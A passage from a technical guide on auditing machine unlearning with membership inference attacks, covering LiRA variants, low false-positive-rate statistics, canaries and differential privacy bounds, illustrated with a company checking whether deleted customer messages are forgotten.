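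Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, go further and argue that these attacks are a weak privacy threat in general. All three also worked on the LiRA experiments, so the review is not independent support. They say a threatening attack must work on an accurate model that doesn't overfit, and must be right about at least 95% of the records it flags when 10% of candidates are members. It must also be affordable, a condition they base on the test in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of which means are "reasonably likely" to be used. This condition excludes attacks that cost as much as training the model, including any version of LiRA that trains several reference models from scratch.

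These are good reasons to doubt that a stranger could use LiRA to expose the company's customers, but they matter less for an audit. The company knows which messages it deleted, and it has the base model, the fine-tuning data and the unlearning code. It doesn't have to guess how common deleted messages are, and it can set thresholds using the tested model's own scores, as long as it measures success on different messages. In 2024 Hayes and colleagues accepted that their attacker was unrealistic in most settings. They defended the choice by arguing that privacy is a worst-case property and that testing with a weaker attacker can give a false sense of security. Jebreel and colleagues agree that LiRA is useful to auditors for estimating an upper bound on leakage, and add that disagreement between runs doesn't mean a particular released model is safe.

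The auditor's extra knowledge does not answer the point about training, because how much a model overfits does not depend on what the auditor knows. The classifiers that Hayes and colleagues attacked in 2024 were only 73% accurate on new images, partly because they were trained without the usual altered copies of each image. U-LiRA might find less trace of the forgotten data in better models. Jebreel and colleagues did not attack unlearned models, so their results can't show how much less.

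A lower attack score on a well-trained model may mean that the model retains less about individual records, or that the attack is worse at detecting what the model retains. The offline results show that the second can happen. On the pre-trained models, offline LiRA had an AUC of 0.499 and caught 0.1% of training images at an FPR of 0.1%, no better than guessing. The full attack caught five times as many. A tester who used only the offline version would have found no sign of training data in models that had trained on about 25,000 of the images and unlearned none of them. Since the company also fine-tunes a pre-trained model, it can't assume that the offline version, which needs less compute, is enough.

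### Fitting the attack to the unlearning method

An attack that takes little compute is enough if it succeeds. If a loss threshold can pick out deleted messages, for example, the company knows that unlearning has failed. Such attacks may also be good enough for comparing unlearning methods, because the population attack and U-LiRA ranked the methods in a similar order in the 2024 experiments. The company needs a strong attack when it wants to use the attack's failure as evidence that the model has forgotten the messages.

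The attack also has to measure something the unlearning method was not tuned for. SCRUB, for example, stops when the model's accuracy on the forget set is close to its accuracy on similar held-out records. An attack that compares the average accuracy of the two groups will then score near chance almost by construction, whether or not the model still remembers individual records.

The company can afford repeated fine-tuning, so it could run U-LiRA as follows:

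1. Pool the 1,000 deleted and 1,000 held-out messages. For each reference model, choose a random half of the pool, fine-tune the base model on that half and the retain set, and then unlearn that half. With 128 reference models, each message has about 64 "in" scores and 64 "out" scores, and every forget set is the same size as the real one. The size matters because some unlearning methods work worse on small forget sets.
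2. Copy the real procedure exactly, including the number of epochs, the unlearning settings and the rule for when to stop. Outsiders have to guess these details. For image classifiers, Carlini and colleagues found that a wrong guess about the model's architecture made little difference, while a wrong guess about how training altered the pictures cost the attack the most.
3. Plot the scores of some messages to see whether normal curves fit them. Unlearning can split a message's scores into two clusters, one where it worked and one where it didn't. In an invented example of this kind, Hayes and colleagues gave the two clusters nearly the same overall mean and spread as the "out" scores. U-LiRA was right only 58% of the time, but replacing the normal curves with smooth curves drawn from the scores themselves raised this to nearly 80%. For a real CIFAR-10 image, the same change raised the accuracy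 from 50.1% to 55.6%.
4. Set aside some of the reference models as practice targets, and choose the score, the type of curve and the treatment of spreads on them. The number of models alone doesn't settle the last choice. On the pre-trained classifiers, Jebreel and colleagues had 256 reference models, and a shared spread still caught more training images than separate ones, 0.8% against 0.5% at an FPR of 0.1%.
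5. Attack the practice targets both before and after unlearning, then fix every setting and attack the real model once. If the attack can't identify the messages in practice targets that have not unlearned them, its failure on the real model says nothing about forgetting.

For the retraining claim, the company would also need "out" models fine-tuned on the retain set alone.

An outside tester who has only the released model can't do most of this. They could use quantile regression, or RMIA with a few reference models trained on a guess at the original procedure. If such an attack fails, they should name it in their conclusion and say that they could not adapt it to the unlearning method.

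## Reading the result at low false-positive rates

Any attack the company chooses gives each message a score, but the company still has to decide how high a score counts as evidence that the model retains the message. A few exposed messages barely change the AUC, so the company should look at the result at a low FPR. That result depends on only a handful of messages, so the company has to set the threshold and count the flagged messages carefully.

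### Setting the threshold before the test

The company can proceed in four steps:

1. Choose the FPR before scoring any message with the tested model. A tester who looks at the whole ROC curve first can usually find some point where chance has pushed the TPR above the FPR.
2. Divide the held-out messages into two parts, and set the threshold on the first part.
3. Apply the threshold once to the deleted messages and to the second part of the held-out messages, and count the flags in each group.
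4. Report both counts as well as the percentages, and plot the ROC curve on logarithmic axes.

Suppose the company develops the attack and sets its threshold using 750 deleted and 750 held-out messages, leaving 250 of each for the test. For an FPR of 1%, it puts the threshold at the eighth-highest of the 750 held-out scores, so that seven messages score above it. A different 750 held-out messages would have given a different threshold, and the true FPR of a threshold set this way can easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.9%. The company therefore needs the other 250 held-out messages to check the FPR.

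Setting the threshold and counting the errors on the same records can make an ineffective attack look precise, as results from Jebreel and colleagues show. They aimed for an FPR of 0.001% with about 25,000 held-out images, which allows only 0.25 false positives. The threshold therefore had to lie above every held-out score, so every version of LiRA had a measured FPR of zero and a precision of 100%, even offline LiRA on the pre-trained classifiers, which did no better than guessing. When the thresholds came from the reference models instead, offline LiRA's precision on these classifiers fell to 56% with training images making up half the candidates.

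On an ordinary ROC plot 10 centimetres wide, false-positive rates below 0.1% fit into a tenth of a millimetre, while a logarithmic axis from 0.001% to 100% gives each factor of ten 2 centimetres. *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective* (2026) calls the logarithmic plot the best way to analyse an attack, and uses the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% for numerical comparisons. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports a partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve, and argues that it is more stable than a single point. Partial AUC values need a baseline beside them, because guessing gives only 0.00005 up to an FPR of 1%.

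### Choosing between 1%, 0.1% and lower

A lower FPR makes a small number of exposed messages easier to detect. In the earlier example with ten fully exposed messages and 990 at chance, an attack with an FPR of 1% flags about 20 deleted messages and 10 held-out ones. If the flags fell on the two groups at random, a split at least that favourable to the attack would occur about one time in 20. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack flags about 11 deleted messages and one held-out message, and a split at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in 300.

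A very strict threshold misses messages that the model only partly exposes, and the tester needs far more held-out records to measure its false-positive rate (FPR). Ten expected false positives are a reasonable minimum. The actual count then typically varies by about three, so the tester knows the FPR to within roughly a third. With only one expected false positive, the tester has a 37% chance of seeing none.

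| FPR | Held-out records for ten expected false positives | Held-out records needed to show the FPR is no higher, if the attack flags none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |

The last column uses 95% confidence.

Very low target false-positive rates are also hard to match. Jebreel and colleagues used the reference models to set thresholds for full LiRA on the pre-trained classifiers. For a target of 0.001%, the actual rate averaged 0.017%, 17 times the target, while for a target of 0.1% it averaged 0.112%. At the other extreme, Carlini and colleagues criticize earlier papers whose results correspond to false-positive rates of 3% to 40%, which they consider too high to mean much in practice.

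With 1,000 held-out messages, the company should choose 1% as its main operating point. It can also show the curve down to 0.1%, where a single message determines the result. If it set aside 10,000 suitable messages before fine-tuning, it could use 0.1% instead. It can't increase the number of deleted messages, but it can easily add held-out messages, as long as they match the deleted ones.

### What small counts can show

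Suppose the attack flags none of the 250 held-out test messages. The measured FPR is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If the true rate is f, the chance of no flags among n independent records is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If there are no false positives in 250 messages, the 95% upper confidence bound on the false-positive rate (FPR) is about 3/250, or 1.2%, by the *rule of three*. The company therefore can't say that it tested at an FPR of 0.1%.

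When the attack does flag some records, the tester can use an exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934. It relies on the binomial distribution and doesn't assume that the error follows a normal curve, an assumption that works badly for small counts. For k flags among n records, the lower limit is the rate at which k or more flags would have a probability of 2.5%. The upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. Statistical software finds both limits from the beta distribution:

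lower limit = 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1)

upper limit = 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k)

Suppose the attack flags 15 of the 250 deleted messages and 2 of the 250 held-out ones.

| Group | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted messages | 15 of 250 | 6.0% | 3.4% to 9.7% |
| Held-out messages | 2 of 250 | 0.8% | 0.1% to 2.9% |

The intervals don't overlap. If the attack had picked its 17 messages at random from the 500, 15 or more of them would have been deleted messages only about one time in 1,000. This is strong evidence that the attack can distinguish some deleted messages from held-out ones, whatever the AUC is. The size of the leak is much less certain. The company can't report "a TPR of 6% at an FPR of 1%" as if it knew both rates, because the FPR could be almost 3%.

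*Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning* (Tobaben, Jälkö et al., 2024) reports these intervals for every TPR from a single training run. For repeated runs, its error bars extend from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit. This is sensible because the interval for one run doesn't measure how the result would change with another random seed. The interval also assumes that the records are independent. If several deleted messages from one customer repeat the same text, the attack may flag them together, making the true uncertainty larger.

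### One threshold can give each record a different error rate

An FPR of 1% is an average over the held-out messages. The usual way of computing it for LiRA pools the scores of many records and models and applies one threshold to all of them. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) prove that this pooled FPR equals the average of the records' own false-positive rates, which can vary widely.

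The variation arises even though LiRA calibrates its score to each record. Suppose the tester flags every record with a likelihood ratio above 10, and a record's "in" and "out" curves are normal with equal spread. If the curves are two standard deviations apart, the tester will falsely flag the record for 1.6% of models that never trained on it. If they are only half a standard deviation apart, the tester will do so for fewer than one in a million such models, because the record's ratio hardly ever reaches 10, whether or not the model trained on it.

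Jälkö and colleagues correct this by measuring each score against the record's own "out" curve:

adjusted score = ± (score − mean of "out" scores) / standard deviation of "out" scores

The sign is chosen so that positive values lie in the direction of the "in" curve. If the "out" scores are normally distributed, a single threshold now gives every record the same FPR. That threshold is 2.33 for an FPR of 1% and 3.09 for 0.1%. In the earlier LiRA example, the deleted error log has an adjusted score of 2.0 and the deleted complaint has 3.0. The attack therefore flags only the complaint at an FPR of 1% and neither message at 0.1%.

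To check the correction, Jälkö and colleagues used 4,096 reference models to estimate each record's TPR at its own FPR of 1%, on census data and CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary pooled calculation overestimated the average of these TPRs, while the adjusted scores came close to that average with as few as 64 models. When the two curves have different spreads, the adjusted score is no longer the best possible test, but its FPR stays correct.

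They also found a second source of exaggeration. Testers usually train each reference model on a random half of one fixed pool, so the models share much of their data and vary less than models trained on fresh samples would. If a model trains on N of the pool's N₊ records, sampling theory says that the variance shrinks by a factor of about

f = 1 − N/N₊

With half the pool, f is 0.5, so the curves look narrower and the gap between them, measured in standard deviations, grows by a factor of 1.41. An attack with a true AUC of 0.60 would then appear to have an AUC of 0.64. The simple correction divides the variances by f. On the census data, it tended to overcorrect when models were trained on a large part of the pool, because some variation comes from the training algorithm and does not depend on the pool. A better version estimates the two sources of variation separately, but it requires reference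 models trained on at least two different fractions of a pool.

Both problems make attacks look more successful, so they can't explain why the company's attack failed. They matter if the attack succeeds or if the company compares unlearning methods. The second correction is also less relevant to the company than to an outsider, because it is meant for an attacker who doesn't know the rest of the training data. The company knows its retain set and is asking about one particular model.

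### Different attacks flag different records

An attack's failure to flag a customer's message doesn't prove that the model has forgotten it, because the same attack might flag it when run with a different random seed. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran seven attacks on the same target models, repeating each with six random seeds, and compared which training records each run caught. They measured the overlap between two runs with the *Jaccard index*, the number of records caught by both divided by the number caught by at least one. The average was below 0.4 for every attack except a fixed loss threshold, which involves no randomness. If two runs each catch 100 records, an index of 0.4 means that they have about 57 in common.

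Wang and colleagues measured this at an FPR of 10%, although Jebreel and colleagues cite it as a result for 0.1%. Agreement between different kinds of attack was lower at stricter thresholds. In one experiment with 15,000 training images, most attacks had fewer than 50 images that every run identified at an FPR of 1%, and fewer than 10 at 0.1%.

Jebreel and colleagues also found low agreement, but they retrained the attacked models for each run. At an FPR of 0.1%, LiRA flagged 18,132 images in at least one of 12 runs, but only 2,748 (15%) in all 12. Some of this disagreement may come from the models themselves, because models trained with different seeds can remember different images. Wang and colleagues kept the target model the same, so the disagreement in their experiments came from the attacks alone. Jebreel and colleagues also selected the highest-ranked images instead of setting an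 FPR. With a cutoff that gave almost the same number of images common to all 12 runs, those images made up 34% of all the images selected in at least one run.

Combining attacks can catch some training records that a single run misses. Wang and colleagues ran four attacks six times each and flagged a record if all six runs of at least one attack flagged it. On CIFAR-10, this caught 5.0% of training images at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.0% for the best single run. They set the thresholds using the correct labels of the images they tested, so the improvement may be smaller on new records.

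The company could use the same approach, but it has to set the FPR for the combined rule. If five attacks each have an FPR of 1% and make independent errors, flagging every message that at least one of them flags gives an FPR of 4.9%. Choosing the most successful of the five after seeing the results creates the same problem.

### What share of the flags are right

For someone trying to learn whether a particular message was deleted, the important number is precision, which depends on how common deleted messages are among the candidates. Suppose someone has N messages, of which a share π were deleted. The attack correctly flags π × N × TPR of them and wrongly flags (1 − π) × N × FPR. Dividing the correct flags by all flags removes N:

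precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

In the company's test, half the messages were deleted, so precision is 15/17, or 88%. If there were one deleted message for every 100 others, the same TPR of 6% and FPR of 0.8% would give a precision of 7%. This figure is very rough because the FPR is uncertain. Using the two ends of the FPR's interval, with the TPR still at 6%, gives a range of 2% to 38%.

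If there is one deleted message for every 100 others, an attack needs a TPR 900 times its FPR for 90% of its flags to be correct. With a TPR of 6%, the FPR would have to be below 0.007%. By the rule of three, the company would need to test about 45,000 held-out messages without a false positive to confirm this.

Many published attacks become unreliable when members are rare. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer recalculated precision for 61 combinations of attack and dataset, assuming that 10% of candidates were members, and found that only 16 kept high precision.

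The 15 flags against 2 are evidence that the model still treats some deleted messages differently. This counts against the company's claim even if such messages are so rare in the outside world that the attack would have low precision there.

### AUC can be too pessimistic or too optimistic

The two best deletion detectors in Gulati and Wunder's study had AUCs above 0.99, but their projected precision was only 0.365 to 0.793 with one deleted record for every 100 others. They flagged as many records as had been deleted, measured the TPR and FPR, and calculated precision from those rates.

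A detector's precision falls when deleted records are rarer, even if its TPR and FPR stay the same. Suppose a detector flags 200 records in a test with 200 deleted and 800 retained records, and 187 of the flagged records were deleted. Its TPR is 93.5% (187/200), its FPR is 1.6% (13/800), and its precision is 93.5%. With 100 deleted and 10,000 retained records, the same detector would correctly flag about 94 records and wrongly flag about 163, so its precision would be only 36.5%. Its AUC would stay the same, because AUC doesn't depend on how common deleted records are.

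Even these projections may be too favourable when a detector makes no errors in the test. In that case, Gulati and Wunder assume one false positive among the records tested, which they call a convention, not a confidence bound. For a detector that found every deleted record and wrongly flagged none of 800 retained ones, their rule gives a precision of 89%, while the upper limit from the rule of three gives 73%.

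A low AUC can also mislead a tester into rejecting the attack that works better at a low FPR. On CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with the original LiRA set-up, Jebreel and colleagues found that a single loss threshold had an AUC of 0.600 and offline LiRA had 0.556. But at an FPR of 0.1%, offline LiRA caught 3.3% of the training images, while the loss threshold caught 0.1%, the same as guessing.

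## Testing the records most likely to be remembered

The TPR at a low FPR reveals a few exposed messages far better than the AUC does, but it is still an average over the forget set. Suppose the model fully exposes one of the company's 1,000 deleted messages and has forgotten the rest. At an FPR of 0.1%, the attack flags about two deleted messages and one held-out message, which looks like chance. With 10,000 deleted messages and the same one exposed, the TPR would be even closer to the FPR, but that customer's message would be just as exposed.

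### How one exposed person disappears in the average

*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives an extreme example of this, an imaginary mechanism called "name and shame". It is useless as a model, since it only outputs 1 if one particular record was in the training data and 0 if it wasn't. This completely exposes the person that record belongs to and reveals nothing about any other record.

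Suppose a tester has a collection of |D| records, trains on a random half and holds out the rest. The attacker flags the target record whenever the output is 1, and flags each of the other records at random with probability r. Averaged over random splits, the target makes up a share 1/|D| of each half, so

TPR = 1/|D| + (1 − 1/|D|) × r

FPR = (1 − 1/|D|) × r

The TPR is therefore only 1/|D| higher than the FPR. No attack on this mechanism can do better, which gives the bound that Aerni and colleagues state:

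TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the difference is at most 0.002 percentage points. The mechanism would pass any test based on these two rates, and it would look even safer with a larger training set.

Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, had already argued against averaging privacy over people. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much one person's data can change the result of a computation. Some researchers have proposed weaker versions that allow more accurate results by assuming the data is typical. Steinke and Ullman object that these versions can fail to protect people who are not typical. In their example, someone publishes the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who tested positive for COVID-19, which is over a billion dollars. From this figure, which can't be taken back once published,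 readers can guess that Jeff Bezos is one of the 100.

### Error rates over records and over training runs

A tester can measure the false positive rate (FPR) for a single record by training many models without it and counting how often the attack wrongly flags it. This rate can be very different from the usual FPR, which averages over held-out records. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 held-out messages, flags the same one in every model, and never flags the others. Its FPR over records is 0.1%, but its FPR for that message over training runs is 100%, so a flag on that message is no evidence that a model was trained on it.

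A customer who asks about one message needs the false-positive rate over training runs, which is the chance that the attack would have flagged the message even if the model had never trained on it.

Aerni and colleagues measured both rates on 20,000 image classifiers, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10. They used 64 of the classifiers as reference models for LiRA and attacked the other 19,936. At an FPR of 0.1% over records, the TPR averaged 4%. They then gave each image its own threshold, so that the attack wrongly flagged it in at most 0.1% of the models not trained on it, or about ten. For the most exposed image, the attack was right in 99.9% of the models trained on it. Luck can't explain a rate that high over nearly 10,000 models, even though choosing the highest of 50,000 rates favours images with lucky results.

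The most exposed images included a bird on a car, a boat on land and people labelled as a truck. Few images were this exposed. When Aerni and colleagues pooled the 500 most exposed images, the true-positive rate was 63%.

An attack's success rate across training runs describes the training procedure rather than any one model. If the attack can identify a message in half of all models, the company's released model may or may not be one of them. A rate close to 100% leaves much less doubt that it is.

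### Planting canaries to save compute

Measuring an FPR of 0.1% for one record takes thousands of models, more than almost anyone can train. Aerni and colleagues therefore planted *canaries*, records chosen because a model is likely to memorize them, and pooled the results across them. They used 500 canaries and 64 models, and trained a random half of the models on each canary. All the models also trained on the same 49,500 other images. They attacked each model in turn, using the other 63 as reference models.

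This gives 500 × 64 = 32,000 scores, half of them from models that never trained on the canary being scored. An FPR of 0.1% then allows 16 false positives, enough to measure the rate roughly.

The method again produces an average, so it works only if every canary is about as exposed as the most exposed real record. Ordinary images with random wrong labels met this condition well. A model that has memorized a mislabelled picture of a cat gives the wrong label a much higher probability than a model that never trained on the picture. The ROC curve for these canaries was close to the curve for the single most exposed image and took a small fraction of the computation to produce.

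Canaries also changed how privacy methods ranked. Aerni and colleagues tested five methods meant to protect training data, none of them an unlearning method. One trained its final model only on synthetic images. It had the lowest TPR of the five on ordinary images, 1.3% at an FPR of 0.1%, but the second highest on mislabelled canaries, 72.2%. A tester who ranked unlearning methods by average leakage could similarly overrate one that leaks heavily on the records most likely to be remembered.

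### How RULI tests unlearning

Naderloui and colleagues apply this idea to unlearning in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, with an attack called RULI. To pick its targets, they ran LiRA with 256 reference models on a classifier trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They labeled 627 images "vulnerable" because LiRA could identify them as training images at an FPR of 0.01%. They labeled an image "protected" if LiRA gave it an almost exactly 50% chance of being a training image.

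They then split the chosen images into one group that the model would learn and then unlearn and another that it would never be trained on, so the held-out images were as unusual as the deleted ones. A classifier given only the images told the two groups apart with 52% accuracy, about the same as guessing.

RULI uses one set of reference models to test both the membership claim and the retraining claim. For each image, the *privacy test* takes its "out" curve from models that unlearned other images, and the *retraining test* from models that never went through unlearning. Naderloui and colleagues present the retraining test as an auditing tool because a real attacker couldn't run it.

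An unlearning method can do well on one test and badly on the other. ℓ1-sparse removes a network's smallest weights and then trains it further on the retain set. Averaged over ten runs, the privacy test was right for 54.4% of the vulnerable images, little better than guessing, but the retraining test was right for 81.1%. In a separate comparison, unlearning had damaged the model's memory of unusual images it was supposed to keep. The ℓ1-sparse model correctly classified only 45% of the vulnerable images in its retain set, compared with 96% for a retrained model.

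### What the average hid

The table shows the privacy test's results for two other methods on CIFAR-10. GA+ raises the loss on the forget set and then trains on the retain set. SCRUB trains the model to move away from its old predictions on the forget set while keeping them on the retain set.

| Forget set | Images attacked | GA+: AUC | GA+: TPR at 1% FPR | SCRUB: AUC | SCRUB: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
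| Random images | Random | 0.56 | 7% | 0.52 | 3% |
| Vulnerable images only | Vulnerable | 0.61 | 6% | 0.57 | 5% |
| Vulnerable and protected | Protected | 0.52 | 0% | 0.58 | 0% |
| Vulnerable and protected | Vulnerable | 0.76 | 22.75% | 0.74 | 8.5% |

After GA+ on the mixed forget set, the attack found none of the protected images at a false positive rate of 1%, but nearly a quarter of the vulnerable ones. These figures are rough because they come from a single run with a few hundred images in each group, but sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

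Suppose 25 of the company's 1,000 deleted messages were as exposed as these vulnerable images, and the attack did no better than chance on the other 975. At an FPR of 1%, the attack would flag about 15 deleted messages and 10 held-out ones. A split at least that favourable to the attack would occur by chance about one time in five. If the company tested the 25 messages separately, the attack would flag about six of them, compared with fewer than one expected by chance.

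Both methods left vulnerable images more exposed when unlearning them together with protected ones. Naderloui and colleagues suspect this happens because each unlearning step averages the changes for a small batch of records, and the average may be too weak to remove the images that the model memorized most. When they grouped the forget set into batches by degree of memorization, SCRUB's TPR fell to 3%. Averaging can't be the whole explanation, because NegGrad+ left vulnerable images slightly more exposed when it unlearned them alone (21% against 18%).

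For SCRUB, the choice of targets mattered more than the choice of attack. Naderloui and colleagues ran their own version of U-LiRA on random images from one class and got a TPR of 1.1% at an FPR of 1%. Switching to vulnerable images in a mixed forget set raised the TPR to 8.6%. Keeping the random images and switching to RULI raised it only to 1.7%, while making both changes raised it to 11.8%.

Even among ordinary records, a per-record attack can find exposure that a population attack misses. Naderloui and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on Tiny-ImageNet and used SCRUB to unlearn 250 random images. A population attack had an AUC of 0.496 and a TPR of 1% at an FPR of 1%, about what random guessing would give. RULI, a per-record attack, had an AUC of 0.597 and a TPR of 6% at the same FPR. With 250 images in each group, RULI flagged 15 deleted images and two or three held-out ones.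 These counts are small, so the size of the leak is uncertain.

They also tested two small language models that had memorized seven-token sequences during fine-tuning. RULI identified up to 54% of the unlearned sequences at a false positive rate of 1%, without any canaries.

### Choosing targets and canaries for the company

The company can look for exposed messages in its real forget set, and it can plant canaries in practice runs. It has already trained the released model, so canaries can only test its unlearning procedure. It could proceed as follows:

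1. Rank all the deleted and held-out messages by how well LiRA identifies each one in practice models before unlearning. Take the top 2% or 3% of each group by the same rule, so that the comparison stays fair.
2. Add the messages whose scores unlearning pushes furthest from their level in models that never trained on them, since the first ranking can miss over-forgotten messages.
3. Add messages that are likely to be memorized because of their content. These include atypical messages, such as one in a language that no other customer uses, and messages with a reply that contradicts the company's usual answer, which are the closest equivalent of mislabelled images.
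4. Write canaries of the same kinds, such as an ordinary question with a randomly chosen reply or an invented account number.
5. Plant a random half of the canaries in each practice run, and unlearn them together with ordinary messages. With 200 canaries and 128 runs, the company would have 12,800 scores from runs that left the canary out, and would expect about 13 false positives at an FPR of 0.1%.
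6. Fix the list of targets before scoring the released model.

A message's length and when the model saw it may matter too, although the image experiments can't show how much. A long message gives the attack more tokens to measure, so small changes in the model's predictions can add up. The model has less chance to forget a message it saw near the end of training, because it trains on fewer other messages afterward. If the company goes through its data several times in random order, timing should matter less because the last pass includes every message. The company can check length and timing against the ranking from its practice models.

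The canaries must not share a pattern that the model can learn. If a tester planted hundreds of pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land and would not need to memorize any single picture. Each canary would then look safer than one such picture would be on its own. Random labels avoid this because they have no pattern to learn. The company should give each canary its own random details instead of reusing one template.

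Canaries can also interfere with one another during unlearning, as the random strings did in the PaLM 2 experiment by Hayes and colleagues.

Similar records can also make a canary more exposed. SELENA, which Aerni and colleagues tested, trains its final model to copy predictions about each record from models that did not train on that record. On mislabelled canaries, the attack had a TPR of 13.8% at an FPR of 0.1%. When Aerni and colleagues added a correctly labelled copy of each canary to the pool of planted images, the TPR rose to 52.7%, because models trained on the canary could pass its wrong label to the final model through their predictions about the copy. If support agents often quote customers' messages in their replies, the company should also test some canaries with a quoted copy in the retain set.

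The right canary also depends on the training method. Wrong labels have no effect on models that learn from unlabelled images, so for those models Aerni and colleagues used pictures from another collection, ImageNet, each from a different class.

### Whether canaries exaggerate the risk

Canaries exaggerate the risk to an average record because testers choose them to do so. In *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning*, Fu, Naderloui and colleagues (2026) use random forget sets instead of worst-case ones. They consider random sets more realistic because an outside attacker doesn't control what people delete. Random sets are a reasonable choice for estimating how much an unlearning method usually leaks.

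A promise made to every customer should be tested on the records most likely to be remembered. Vulnerable records occur naturally, and they may be more common in a forget set than in the training data as a whole. In *The Privacy Onion Effect*, Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) point out that people whose data appears most at risk may be the most likely to request deletion. Naderloui and colleagues found that the leak does not depend on filling the forget set with canaries. When they reduced the canaries from about 55% of the forget set to 5%, RULI still identified 8.7% of them at a false positive rate of 1% after SCRUB.

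If a canary is exposed, the company can conclude that the procedure can leave a record of that kind exposed, but not that the released model exposes any customer's message. The company can judge how realistic its canaries are by comparing them with the most exposed real messages in the same practice runs. If the canaries are far more exposed than any real message, they overstate the risk to customers.

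### Exposure changes when other records leave

A list of vulnerable records can go out of date as the training data changes. Carlini and colleagues used LiRA to rank the CIFAR-10 training images by how exposed they were. At an FPR of 0.01%, the attack had a TPR of 1.5% on all 50,000 images, but only 0.1% on the 45,000 least exposed. When they removed the other 5,000 and retrained, the TPR on the remaining 45,000 rose from 0.1% to 0.6%. They call this the *privacy onion effect*, because removing one layer of exposed records exposes another.

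Removing 5,000 random images had almost no effect, so the smaller training set was not the cause. Two independent rankings agreed almost perfectly, which makes measurement noise an unlikely explanation.

The effect seems to be local, in that an unusual image becomes more exposed when the few images that resemble it are removed. In one case, removing ten carefully chosen images raised the attack's accuracy on another image from 66% to 81%. Carlini and colleagues also chose ten images that had been almost perfectly safe from the attack and removed the 25 most influential images for each. The attack's average accuracy on those ten rose from about 51% to 57%.

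Deletion can therefore make retained messages easier to identify. Fu and colleagues report a similar change over whole retain sets. Their attack classified 80% of the retained CIFAR-10 images as training images before deletion and 91% after retraining without the forget set. They don't give the false positive rate for this comparison, so the attack may have flagged more images whether or not they were used in training.

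With approximate unlearning, a deleted message may pass the test only because similar messages hide its trace, and it could become exposed when other customers delete those messages. The company should repeat the test after each large batch of deletions and include the retained and previously deleted messages that most resemble the newly deleted ones.

### False alarms when testing every message

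Since the company made its promise to each customer, it might want to test all 1,000 deleted messages separately. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026), in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes*, warn that a test with an FPR of 0.1% would then flag one record on average even if nothing leaked, and that a few more flags would not stand out. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

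1 − 0.999^1000 = 63%

Four or more false alarms would occur only about 2% of the time, so four flags would be good evidence that the model exposes something. They would not show which of the four messages are exposed.

To make a claim about a particular message, the company needs a stricter threshold. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% chance over 1,000 messages, each message gets an FPR of 0.005%, and its score has to be 3.89 standard deviations from the mean of its "out" curve instead of 3.09. The company can't check such a low rate directly, because by the rule of three it would have to train about 60,000 models without the message and see no false positives. With only 64 "out" scores per message, it has to assume the normal curve is accurate far into the tail.

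A short list of targets makes this easier. If the company fixes a list of 25 messages before it scores the released model, it can test each one at an FPR of 0.2%, and the threshold falls to 2.88. Suppose unlearning leaves a message's scores four standard deviations from its "out" curve on average, with the same spread. The attack would then detect the message 87% of the time as one of 25 targets, but only 54% as one of 1,000.

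The company can't use the released model's scores to choose the list, because the 25 highest scores out of 1,000 will include most of the false alarms. It also shouldn't treat a second attack on the same model as an independent check. New reference models would correct a badly estimated curve, but if random variation in training gave the released model an unusual score for a message, that score would be just as unusual in the second attack.

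Evidence about individuals also matters legally, because draft guidelines that the European Data Protection Board published in July 2026 treat data, including trained models, as anonymous only if the likelihood of re-identification is insignificant for every individual. Brännvall and colleagues note that attack-based tests get most of their statistical power by pooling many records, and they leave open what such a test can establish about one person. They add that nobody can repeat the comparison after the original data is gone. The company should therefore test the messages on its list before it destroys its last copies.

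## Turning attack results into a bound on leakage

At a false positive rate of 1%, the RULI attack flagged 22.75% of the vulnerable images deleted with GA+. These rates describe one attack at one threshold. Auditors often convert such a pair into a single number, ε (epsilon), which measures leakage on the same scale as mathematical privacy guarantees.

### What ε and δ measure

Differential privacy is a property of a procedure, such as training, that involves chance and can therefore produce many different models from the same data. Take two datasets that differ by one record, and let S be any set of possible models. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if

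P(model trained with the record is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(model trained without it is in S) + δ

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference to the result. If ε is 1, adding or removing the record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, apart from a small allowance δ, often about 0.00001, for outcomes that break this rule. The guarantee has to hold for every record and every dataset.

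(ε, δ)-unlearning, the guarantee that Sarmasarkar and colleagues audited, applies the same inequality to unlearned and retrained models. It must hold for every forget set. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) uses a weaker version that covers one dataset and one forget set.

The table shows what an attacker could achieve against one record under differential privacy with δ = 0. The last column assumes that the record had a 50% chance of being in the training data.

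| ε | Highest TPR at 1% FPR | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR | Highest share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 52.5% |
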